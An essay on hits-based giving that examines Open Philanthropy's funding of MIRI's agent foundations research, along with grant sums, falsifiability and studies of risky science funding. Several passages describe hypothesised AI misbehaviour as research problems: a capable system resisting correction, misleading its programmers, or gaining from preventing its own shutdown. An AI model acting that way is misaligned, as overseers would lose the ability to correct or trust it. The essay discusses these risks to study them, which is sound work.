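# Hits-based giving and the funding of AI alignment theory that cannot yet be evaluated

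## Agent foundations research, its main funder and what "cannot be evaluated" means

In hits-based giving, a donor chooses grants for their expected value and accepts that most of them will fail. The donor counts on a few very large successes, the hits, to make up for the failures. Holden Karnofsky described the approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he then ran. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would consider work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough.

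In the same year, Open Philanthropy began to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then doing mathematical research meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It gave the money despite strong reservations about the research, which it found especially difficult to evaluate. A donor who expects most grants to fail and also cannot judge the work needs a way to tell a promising long shot from a project that no result could count against, and hits-based giving may not provide one.

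### MIRI and its research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI (2024), the founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems whose goals are good for people. For some years it mainly publicised the problem and built communities of people who cared about it. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main activity.

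The research programme it took up was agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should form beliefs and make decisions. An "agent" here is any system that forms beliefs about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Much of the older theory places the agent outside its environment, receiving observations and sending back actions. But a real AI system is a physical part of the world it reasons about, and it is too small to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

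Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They start from the premise that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system much more capable than people would by default have reasons to acquire resources and resist correction. They split the task of preventing this into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying goals worth pursuing, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their own mistakes. Reliability offered the most questions that researchers could work on immediately. MIRI calls this part highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and it is the part most people have in mind when they argue about whether the research was worth funding.

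Four topics come up repeatedly in that argument. Logical uncertainty is the uncertainty of a reasoner who knows every relevant fact but lacks the time or computing power to work out what follows. Decision theory is the study of what makes one action better than another, and MIRI concentrated on awkward cases, such as an agent playing a game against an exact copy of itself. Reflective reasoning is a system's reasoning about computations similar to its own, including those of a successor too clever for it to predict move by move. Logical induction, a 2016 result by MIRI researchers, is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them over time, so that no efficiently computable betting strategy could make unlimited winnings against them while risking only a limited stake.

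Research on these topics produces definitions, theorems and sometimes proofs that a hoped-for method cannot exist, rather than designs for AI systems. A long chain of argument connects these results to the safety of any system someone might build.

Agent foundations was also MIRI's main focus for less time than its reputation suggests. Between 2017 and 2020 the institute prioritized different, more engineering-heavy alignment projects. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led MIRI in those years, wrote that this newer push had "largely failed". Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. Since 2023 MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

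### The funder and the grants

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, whose method is nearly the opposite. GiveWell researches charities and recommends those with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 it formed a partnership called GiveWell Labs with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The partners renamed the project Open Philanthropy in 2014, and it became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it changed its name again, to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It made all four of the grants below under the name Open Philanthropy.

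Coefficient Giving is a large funder, and MIRI received a small part of its giving. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put its total giving at $7 billion, most of it from Tuna and Moskovitz. It never applied the hits-based approach to all of its giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, described much of the giving as hits-based, but the funder also supported GiveWell's top charities, partly because Karnofsky was uneasy about betting only on unconventional work.

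Open Philanthropy made four grants to MIRI for general support, which means that MIRI could spend the money on whatever it thought best.

| Year | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years |
| Total | $14,606,250 | |

The grant periods overlap, so the yearly sums are larger than the table suggests. In 2016 MIRI's budget was roughly $2 million a year, and the $500,000 grant was about a quarter of that. The funder aimed to cover about half with the next grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The 2019 figure includes money the funder added that November (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). MIRI (2020) estimated that the last grant and the remainder of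 the one before it came to about 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from donors other than Open Philanthropy's main funders.

MIRI's donor list, *Top Contributors*, shows a slightly higher total of $15,925,143 from Open Philanthropy. The list counts all past support and any matching funds that a donation brought in. Open Philanthropy also made at least one smaller grant for a specific project. Vitalik Buterin, the next largest donor on the list, gave about a third as much.

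The $14.6 million is not a measure of spending on agent foundations, because the money was unrestricted and most of it arrived after MIRI had shifted its main effort to other alignment research. This is even more true of the $10 million that MIRI received early in 2026, when research was no longer its first priority. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) names Moskovitz himself as the donor of the $10 million.

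### Expected value and the likelihood ratio

The expected value of a grant is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Open Philanthropy illustrated this with two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, the two have the same expected value, and a donor who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one.

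A donor who made ten independent grants of the risky kind, each with a 10% chance of success, would have about a one in three chance of seeing no successes (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A run of failures is therefore poor evidence that the donor chose badly. This is why hits-based giving requires patience, and also why it worries people who want to know when a donor should stop waiting.

In the imaginary case the donor knows the 10%. In a real one somebody has to estimate it, and then revise the estimate as evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio measures how large the revision should be. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false:

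likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

To update, one multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose a donor thinks a research programme has a 10% chance of being valuable, which is odds of 1 to 9. The donor also thinks a valuable programme would have a 60% chance of producing an impressive theorem within two years, and a worthless one a 30% chance. If the theorem appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, the odds become 2 to 9, and the probability rises from 10% to about 18%. If no theorem appears, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, and the probability drops to about 6%.

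Suppose instead that clever people produce impressive theorems 60% of the time whether or not their programme has any value. The ratio is then 1, so after two years the donor's estimate of the programme's value should not have changed, even if the theorem is admirable as mathematics.

The numbers in the example also show that if the appearance of a theorem would raise the donor's confidence, its absence must, as a matter of arithmetic, lower that confidence at least a little.

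### Four meanings of "cannot be evaluated"

Any competent logician could check MIRI's mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein mention, for instance, that one group of researchers had defined an attractive way of assigning starting probabilities to logical statements, and that Sawin and Demski then proved that no computer could approximate it. The difficulty was judging whether such work would make advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy attributed part of this difficulty to a shortage of judges, because MIRI was outside mainstream academia, its research often fell within no established subfield, and few people clearly had the background to assess it. That shortage explains why an assessment was hard to get in 2016, but not what sort of project the judges would have been assessing. When applied to the project itself, "cannot be evaluated" could mean four different things.

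"Cannot be evaluated" may mean only that success is improbable. A person who applies for a job along with four hundred others will most likely be turned down, but will learn the result. A rejection is weak evidence about the applicant, because good candidates are usually rejected too. An offer would be strong evidence, because poor candidates hardly ever get one. Similarly, a donor learns little from each failure of a long-shot research project but would learn a great deal from a success. A donor with many such projects can therefore learn from the hit rate, the share of them that turn out to be hits.

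Success may also show only after many years. Someone who plants a walnut tree for timber may not live to see it felled, but a forester knows roughly what a healthy walnut looks like after five years. Soares and Fallenstein expected their work to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred, because it would be most useful when somebody set out to design such a system. A funder who cannot wait that long has to rely on early signs, and for a new kind of theory there may be nobody who knows what early progress looks like.

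A third possibility is that success will be visible but nobody will be able to trace it to the grant. If parents read to their daughter every night and she becomes an excellent student, a comparison of several thousand families could estimate the average effect of reading, but not how much it helped her. AI safety doesn't have thousands of cases to compare. If advanced AI goes well, many researchers, companies and governments will have played some part, and nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without MIRI. Much ordinary philanthropy, including campaigns to change a law, has the same problem, and donors commonly deal with it by reconstructing who influenced whom. These reconstructions can be informative, but they leave a lot of room for generous interpretations.

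The last meaning is that no result would count as failure. A football supporter believes his scarf is lucky. When his team wins, he credits the scarf, and when the team loses, he thinks the defeat would have been worse without it. He gets a prompt, clear result every week, but he treats every result as consistent with his belief. The belief would become refutable if he agreed to wear the scarf to alternate matches and to give it up if the team did no better with it on.

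Only the scarf is an example of unfalsifiability. The job application, the walnut tree and the bedtime reading can all turn out badly, even if the bad result comes late or is hard to interpret. But all four can look the same to a donor for a long time. The donor spends money, intelligent people report progress, and nothing happens that an outsider would recognise as success. A project may also fit more than one description. Research with low odds and a distant payoff becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters explain away each bad sign, and a donor may not notice when that begins.

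People disagree about which of these descriptions fits agent foundations. Its defenders say that its odds of success are uncertain and that its value would become clear late. Its harshest critics suspect that somebody would have found a reason to continue the work whatever happened.

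## The case for accepting that most grants will fail

The argument for backing long shots does not depend on anything specific to AI research. Karnofsky (2016) made it in *Hits-based giving*, published in April 2016, some months before Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI. He meant it to apply to work as different as criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare.

The two imaginary grants of equal expected value come from this essay. Because their expected values are equal, a donor has no reason to prefer either one. To defend a practice in which most grants fail, Karnofsky also had to show that the best risky opportunities are often better than the best safe ones. He gave three reasons for suspecting that they are.

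One was the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on raising farm yields in poor countries, which many people regard as the start of the Green Revolution. Karnofsky quoted Wikipedia, which credits this spread of high-yielding crops with saving over a billion people from starvation. According to Jonathan Eig's book *The Birth of the Pill*, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky's other example was the conservative legal movement in the United States. Steve Teles, who wrote a history of the movement, argued that its donors paid for long-term projects whose success they could not predict, and that they ended up changing how the legal profession works. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects and left open whether the effects were good. He thought a portfolio with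 one such success and many failures would still have done very well per dollar.

He also thought philanthropists have a comparative advantage in taking risks. They usually have less money than governments or investors, but they don't have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide public. They can therefore fund ideas that are unproven, that will take decades to matter, or that only somebody with deep knowledge would recognise as important.

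Karnofsky's remaining reason was the similarity to venture capital, in which investors expect most of the start-ups they back to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. He cited *Black Swan Farming*, a 2012 essay by the start-up investor Paul Graham, and thought that the differences between philanthropy and investing made the approach even more suitable for philanthropists. But one difference makes it less suitable. Venture capitalists eventually learn which of their companies were hits from the price at which the shares sell, if they sell at all, and a firm that keeps choosing badly has trouble raising its next fund. A foundation with a rich donor can carry on whatever its record, so the freedom from outside pressure that lets it take good risks also lets it persist in a mistake.

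### The rules Karnofsky set aside

Karnofsky then listed several principles that he considered sound for many decisions but unsuitable for hits-based giving. He judged a principle by whether it was compatible with the best giving opportunities imaginable, and reasoned that it was probably the wrong principle if it would systematically discourage the biggest hits.

That test considers only the hits a rule would have stopped. A rule that would have stopped the Green Revolution might also have stopped a thousand useless projects, and a donor needs to know how many hits and how many failures it would stop to judge whether it was worth having. Karnofsky had a good explanation of why hits often lack strong evidence and expert support at the start, which is that an idea with both will usually have found other funders. But useless ideas lack them too, probably more often. A lack of evidence would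 count in a project's favour only if it were more common among hits than among failures.

Karnofsky dropped the requirement of strong evidence because gathering it takes sustained and expensive work, and because research and campaigns to change policy are hard to test in advance. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer check a grant by reading the studies behind it, as they can with a charity that GiveWell recommends. He acknowledged that people who did not already trust Open Philanthropy would not always find enough in its public explanations to take it at its word.

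A less obvious drawback of accepting a low probability of success is that it makes a donor's bad choices harder to identify. If a donor promised that most grants would work, critics could call each failure a broken promise, but a donor who expects nine in ten to fail can say that each failure was expected. Only the record of the whole portfolio can then show that the donor chose badly, so keeping that record becomes more important.

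Karnofsky was more cautious about experts. He wanted to know what they thought without deferring to them, and he said it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with Open Philanthropy. That condition excludes very little in a small new field, because he defined experts broadly, as people with a lot of experience with an issue, and was willing to side with some of them against others. Most people with long experience in such a field joined because they already believed in the work, so a funder will nearly always find some who agree.

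Karnofsky also did not expect to justify every decision fully in writing. He worried that staff who had to defend each grant in public would avoid those with complicated cases. His example was macroeconomic stabilisation policy, which he considered enormously important and also neglected, partly because it is so hard to explain. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore recommended grants in internal documents, and other employees wrote a version for publication after the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas. The published version may be accurate and still omit whatever persuaded the decision-makers. Instead of a full justification, Karnofsky promised to publish the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process, and what a reader could do to reach a confident opinion.

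Karnofsky's largest concession concerned conflicts of interest and echo chambers. He was part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have. He had made friends through it and lived with some of them. Many of his staff had similar ties, and those who investigated grants were often friends of the people best suited to advise on them or receive the money. Karnofsky would not exclude such people, because he expected a few projects to account for most of the impact and did not want to miss one of them. As a precaution, staff were to disclose their connections to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, learn the main issues for themselves and consult colleagues without such ties. He still expected to recommend some grants that many of his friends supported but few people outside his circle found interesting.

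Each of these concessions is reasonable if the other checks remain in place. A donor can do without strong evidence if independent experts are enthusiastic, and can ignore the experts if the argument is open to public scrutiny. Karnofsky relaxed all of the checks at once, and those that remained were mostly internal to the organisation. He expected outsiders to perceive decisions resting on "speculation, thin evidence and self-reinforcing intellectual bubbles", and he accepted some risk that they would be right.

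### What could still exclude a bad project

Karnofsky proposed working principles for finding the most promising risks, rather than concluding that a donor should fund whatever seems exciting. Some of these principles could lead a funder to turn a project down.

Neglectedness is the easiest to apply. If a cause matched conventional wisdom or served a powerful interest, he wanted to know why nobody else had funded it, and he hesitated to fund anything that suited another donor. He also saw the opposite danger, that other funders may have looked at a project and declined it for good reasons. A donor who learns those reasons can use them to reject a bad project. Considering the worst plausible case can also rule out a project that might do serious damage.

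Considering the best plausible case rules out much less. Karnofsky suggested asking how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and using the answer as a rough measure of importance. This favours projects with the most ambitious goals. A project meant to prevent human extinction will score well however poor its methods are. Requiring tractability, or some prospect of progress, should correct for this, but judging tractability requires some idea of what progress would look like. Karnofsky also thought that goals that seem nearly impossible are often worth pursuing.

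Karnofsky's other principles concern who should decide. He wanted deep knowledge of a field, or a high-trust relationship with someone who had it. He wanted few people to set strategy, since compromise among many tends to produce defensible choices rather than extraordinary ones, and he preferred to support strong leaders with few or no conditions attached. In his ideal case, a trusted staff member is very excited about a person with an unusual approach that few others appreciate, and has already thought about the possible failures and gaps in the argument that Karnofsky asks about.

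This kind of questioning can catch ignorance and haste, but it is much less likely to catch a well-informed person who is committed to a mistaken idea, because that person will have heard the objections before and prepared replies. In a talk that GiveWell (2017) transcribed, Karnofsky described how far he and Cari Tuna, who gave final approval to grants, trusted their program officers. They wanted to be convinced by about half of each officer's grants, measured in dollars. For another 40%, it was enough that they could imagine being convinced if they knew more. They would approve the last 10% even if the grants made no sense to them.

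Karnofsky's essay also explains how a hits-based donor differs from an arrogant one. The hits-based donor communicates uncertainty, works hard to understand the case for and against an idea, and treats people honestly and without coercion. A donor who violated these standards would deserve less trust. But the standards describe the donor rather than the project, so they are of little use in telling a promising long shot from a project that no result could count against. The second standard could help indirectly if the donor found a fatal objection and acted on it.

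Nearly all of these principles apply when a donor is choosing a grant. Karnofsky wrote little about what should happen afterwards, except that he preferred a world in which people pursue ideas that excite them and the better ideas gain support as their value "is demonstrated". He did not say what a funder should do if an idea's value has still not been demonstrated after a long time.

Open Philanthropy's internal procedure went further than the essay. By 2017, according to Karnofsky's talk, staff proposing a grant had to write down what success would look like, how they would decide whether to renew, and measurable predictions with probabilities. For a group campaigning for farm animals in India, they might give an 80% chance that at least one company would make a major pledge within two years. Open Philanthropy could later check whether 80% of the predictions given an 80% chance had come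 true.

A procedure like this could exclude a bad project at renewal, provided that the predictions are related to the project's value. Karnofsky told an audience member that predictions for global catastrophic risks were especially hard to make. For AI safety he proposed intermediate measures: how many people were working on the problem, how many papers came out that Open Philanthropy considered good, and what its technical advisers thought of the people and the research. A research programme could do well on all of these by attracting able people and producing papers that the advisers admired, without making AI any safer.

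### Hits chosen after the fact

Even a donor with excellent judgement needs hits to be large and frequent enough to make up for the failures. Karnofsky's historical examples cannot show that hits are this large and frequent, because he found them by looking for successes.

Suppose a hit does 100 times as much good as a safe grant of the same size, and failures do nothing. The risky portfolio is then better if more than one grant in a hundred is a hit. The Green Revolution and the pill show that hits exist, but to tell whether the hit rate is one in 20 or one in 2,000, a donor would also need to know how many similar projects failed.

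Karnofsky knew of this problem. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, published by Open Philanthropy, he reviewed a casebook of 100 of the highest-achieving foundation projects since 1900. He found some very strong cases, particularly in medical research, but criticised the casebook for not comparing the successes with the failures. When someone at the 2017 event asked whether hits-based giving had historically done better than giving based on measured results, he said he didn't know, and that one reason for trying the approach was to find out. He doubted that anyone could work out the historical return, because "it's too hard to find all the things that didn't work".

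The size of the Green Revolution weakens the objection. If a foundation deserves credit for even a small part of the estimated billion lives saved, that would justify a great many failed grants. But the estimate covers the whole Green Revolution, including the work of governments, plant breeders and farmers. If the foundation's money brought the new crops forward by ten years, its share is the lives saved because they arrived sooner, which is much harder to estimate.

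Each of these examples also produced results that people could eventually observe. A plant breeder can measure the yield of a new wheat variety at the next harvest, and researchers testing a contraceptive can count pregnancies. The funders took a large risk that the research would fail, but they would have found out fairly soon. The conservative legal movement is a closer parallel to research whose value is hard to judge, because its influence spread slowly and had many causes, but a historian could still look back and describe how the legal profession had changed.

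### Scientists who had permission to fail

Better evidence comes from science funding, where researchers can count the failures as well as the successes. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with the story of Mario Capecchi, a biologist who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH funded him but strongly recommended that he drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and within four years had strong evidence that it could work. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

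The story is another hit chosen after the fact, but Azoulay and colleagues follow it with a study that compares two ways of funding biomedical research. The NIH's standard grant typically ran for three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, appointed scientists for about five years at a time and let them change direction whenever they liked. Its first review was lenient, and a scientist who lost the appointment kept some funding for another two years.

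HHMI chose its scientists for their promise, so a simple comparison with other scientists would have been unfair. The researchers compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields but depended on grants from the NIH and elsewhere. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance of an HHMI appointment. They removed four HHMI investigators whose records were too good for any prize winner to match, and 45 prize winners who had hardly any chance of being appointed, which left 69 and 348. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group. Their preferred estimate compares how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, so lasting differences in talent between the groups cancel out.

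| Papers published | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 25% by citations | 31% more |
| Papers in the top 5% | 55% more |
| Papers in the top 1% | 97% more |

The effect was largest among the most cited papers, as one would expect if the scientists were taking larger risks. HHMI investigators also published 35% more "flops", defined as papers that ranked lower by citations than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. If HHMI had merely picked rising stars, one would expect more hits but not more flops. The investigators also moved further from their earlier topics and used newer keywords.

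The timing supports Karnofsky's case for patience. For about three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate, and their rates diverged only after four or five years. A funder who judged the programme at three years would have seen no benefit.

HHMI still ended about 15% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's recent achievements had no detectable effect on the first decision but clearly affected the second. This matches the theory that Azoulay and colleagues set out to test, in which a funder encourages exploration by tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success. Hits-based giving, as Karnofsky described it, tolerates early failure but has no equivalent of the second review.

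Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting scientists who were about to do something bold anyway. HHMI's budgets were also generous, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists did. HHMI investigators were a small elite who received detailed advice from other eminent scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues did not know whether the programme would work on a larger scale. The blog Nintil raised the same doubt, and called the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true". I think the finding that freedom produces more hits and more flops is more secure than the exact percentages.

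Newer research suggests that public funders do avoid risk, which supports Karnofsky's claim that philanthropists have a comparative advantage in taking it. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 cycles of NIH grants between 1980 and 2015, comparing the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on four measures of risk. The riskiest grants' renewal rate was lower by 9.5 percentage points for grants whose papers were unusually likely to be either breakthroughs or failures, 11.1 points for grants whose papers disrupted earlier work, 6.9 points for scientists who had moved away from their own previous research, and 4.0 points for those who had chosen topics far from those of their peers.

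Azoulay and Greenblatt allowed that the penalty might be justified, since scientists may be too optimistic about their own projects. But the riskier grants that won renewal produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that the NIH was turning away some valuable work. Many scientists also seem willing to accept more risk. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that scientists tend to prefer projects on which reviewers disagree, and that following this preference would change about 10% of the NIH's marginal funding decisions. This is evidence about what scientists want to fund, not about how well reviewers predict results.

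In all of these studies, other people could recognise a hit. Capecchi's reviewers changed their minds within four years because he had made the method work. HHMI's successes were papers that thousands of other scientists cited, and Azoulay and Greenblatt could look for citations in patents. The evidence therefore supports patience with projects whose value becomes clear later, but offers much less support for funding work whose value may stay unclear. Citation counts would also be a poor guide to MIRI's research, because much of it took place outside mainstream academia, where fewer people were in a position to cite it.

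### Attempts to count the hits

Eight months after Karnofsky's essay, Peter Wildeford, a donor and writer in the effective altruism movement, proposed measuring the hit rate directly in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Wildeford, 2016). He found hits-based giving plausible but worried that its familiar success stories reflected survivorship bias, the error of looking only at the successes. If funders could not pick winners, he thought, they might in effect be giving at random, and the average project in a promising field could be worse than a proven charity.

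Wildeford suggested taking the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their biggest hits, and dividing it by everything they had spent. If the result was about as good as giving cash directly to poor households, he would be convinced. The study would not need to find every failure, because total spending already includes what the failures cost. He offered $1,500 to anyone who did a satisfactory study.

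By March 2017 Wildeford had a volunteer and, with a colleague, a more detailed plan. The volunteer would rank 20 large funders of foreign aid by how hits-based they were, then choose the top five, the bottom five, and four grants from each. Wildeford and his colleague would judge the 40 grants without knowing which funder had made them. They expected the work to take 70 hours and raised the payment to $2,000. In August Wildeford reported that the original project was not feasible, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and those that did usually began after 2000.

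Open Philanthropy had no such problem with its own grants, and at first it planned to review each of them in depth. Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that it dropped the plan because many grants would fail simply because they were long shots, so tracking each one closely had turned out not to be very informative. Staff would instead hold informal calls with grantees about every six months and note anything that changed their expectations, any lesson about how to give, and any major milestone that had probably made the world better or worse.

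Davis was right that a single failure reveals little about a funder's judgement. But if a funder estimates that each of 100 grants has a 50% chance of working and only ten work, its estimates were far too high. The funder can discover this only if someone records how each grant ended. The new procedure kept part of this information, because staff seeking a renewal still had to score their original predictions and answer the questions they had raised at the start.

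Davis also gave examples of results that were clear enough to learn from. One grant funded a programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The programme placed 58 farmers against a goal of 150, and Open Philanthropy declined to renew the grant, largely for that reason. The numerical goal made the failure easy to see. But two of the farms involved obtained 59 visas for Haitian workers after the grant ended, so the programme may have achieved more than it first appeared to.

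The best candidate for a hit was a set of campaigns against battery cages for hens. Four groups used $3 million from Open Philanthropy to help secure pledges from more than 200 American companies. A government estimate put the number of hens affected at about 225 million. Wildeford had also named these campaigns as a possible hit, but Davis warned that much or all of the success may have been inevitable, because some companies had made pledges before the funding arrived. Davis also wrote that few grantees working on policy, advocacy or building a new field had clearly succeeded or clearly failed.

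In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was seeing tangible wins in farm animal welfare and criminal justice, but still wanted more of a track record before trying to persuade other philanthropists. He also said that freedom from "accountability to near-term outcomes" was one of the advantages that let it work on risks to humanity's long-term future. The wins he cited were in fields where a company makes a pledge or a legislature passes a law.

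More recent accounts from the funder describe many successes. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) mentioned a Nobel Prize for David Baker, a biochemist whose protein design work the funder had supported, and a change to New York City's zoning rules that city planners expected to produce 80,000 homes over 15 years. He also reported that turmoil at the US government's aid agency had halted a large grantee's work. Staff were still making and tracking predictions about their grants, and Berger thought forecasting might be especially useful for catastrophic risks, where other signs of progress can be scarce.

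Coefficient Giving also publishes "Impact Stories" about its grantees, including one from February 2026 on a charity that works to eliminate lead paint. These stories can show that particular grants did a great deal of good, but they can't show the hit rate because they leave out the failures. Karnofsky found the same fault in the casebook. The organisation has made more than 6,000 grants, and it would be informative to know how a random sample of a few hundred turned out, at least in the fields where its staff can recognise a hit.

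## The researchers' case for theory whose value shows late

A hits-based donor needs some reason to think that a project could be a hit. For agent foundations, the reason was an argument that nobody could make advanced AI safe without a much better understanding of reasoning itself. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote a short version of it in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed versions, which they found neither persuasive nor faithful to MIRI's views, so he fell back on a simple one:

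1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to leave the system with catastrophically wrong goals.
4. Designers who lack such an account are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe.

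Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying but doubted that HRAD research would produce an account that applied to real AI systems.

Soares called this a decent summary of MIRI's reasons but corrected the third step. He thought that some mistakes that seem small early in the design process would make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to a choice in the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing its length at the beginning. Programs that lose track of where a text ends can overwrite the memory beyond it, and the decision was still causing security holes decades later. The comparison shows that a minor choice can become hard to undo. But programmers found those holes through use and patched them, so it supports a fear of catastrophe only if the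 first step is also true and people cannot intervene.

Soares did not think an advanced AI system would need flawless code. He expected that a serious flaw would usually stop the system from working or misalign it so obviously that its developers would not release it. This makes the argument more believable, since all large programs contain mistakes, but also harder to test, because MIRI and its critics would both expect a long series of AI systems that work well or fail harmlessly.

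Soares also put less weight than Dewey on unforeseen dangers. MIRI had particular failures in mind, such as a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers, or a goal that matches what people want only while the system is weak. When Dewey asked which research topic addressed which failure, Soares answered that there was usually no simple match, and that he expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once. A donor therefore could not judge a theorem by whether it had made a particular accident less likely.

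### How MIRI chose its problems

The argument leaves open which pieces of understanding are missing. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares (2015) explained that MIRI's researchers looked for them by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the problem were far simpler.

His example was a computer the size of Jupiter with the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. The programmer would not have to worry about human values or limited computing power, but still would not know what program to write.

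Computer scientists do know how to solve many other problems with unlimited computing power. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them to a computer, then scores its answers. The computer can treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the programs that don't fit its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the answers that the remaining programs predict will score highest. This method doesn't require understanding how the programs work, because it uses only the scores they predict.

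The computer would receive no score for the amount of diamond, so it would have to look inside each of its hypotheses about the world, find the carbon atoms and check how they were bonded. It would also have to keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares knew of no way to do this even in principle, and concluded that a basic concept was missing. MIRI selected the problems found by this method that it could work on immediately, that other researchers would probably neglect, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

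Agent foundations researchers did not intend anyone to run the algorithms they developed. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could not play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible continuations. The full search is far too large to run, but practical chess programs depend on the idea. Soares counted 46 years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. If agent foundations follows the same pattern, its practical value might not show for decades.

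Commenters on the essay, among them Jacob Cannell, objected that assuming unlimited computing power might create false problems, because a system with limited resources would switch between several rough models of the world and might never have to locate diamonds in a single true one. Soares replied that the builders of early expert systems, which relied on handwritten rules, could also have concluded that no neater approach existed, before Judea Pearl and others found a general way to represent uncertain reasoning. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks, a messier method, eventually replaced most of the rest.

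MIRI's choice of problems also depended on taste. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) compared the research to tugging on loose threads. He wrote that choosing a thread was largely a matter of mathematical intuition, which he found very hard to convey. He hoped that outsiders could judge these intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving, or failing to solve, the problems it had set itself. Even a record of success would not show whether the solutions made AI safer.

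### Why a useful result may look trivial

Soares published his comments with part of an email that Yudkowsky had written before Open Philanthropy sent MIRI's papers to reviewers in 2016. Yudkowsky expected the most useful ideas in AI safety to have very simple cores. Such an idea might take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think anyone could have come up with it.

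Yudkowsky gave the example of an off switch. Someone begins by joking that an AI should have one, but that it might be dangerous to be the person holding it. Researchers then recognise the open problem of designing a system that gains nothing by either preventing or causing its own shutdown. They solve it first for an idealised system with unlimited computing power, and much later for the kind of AI people actually build. An early proposal by Stuart Armstrong failed completely. Yudkowsky still considered it a lot of progress, because anyone who knew about it would know better than to ignore the problem.

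By contrast, he saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was "flailing around" in a subject it did not yet understand. He thought the complicated parts would not carry over to real AI systems.

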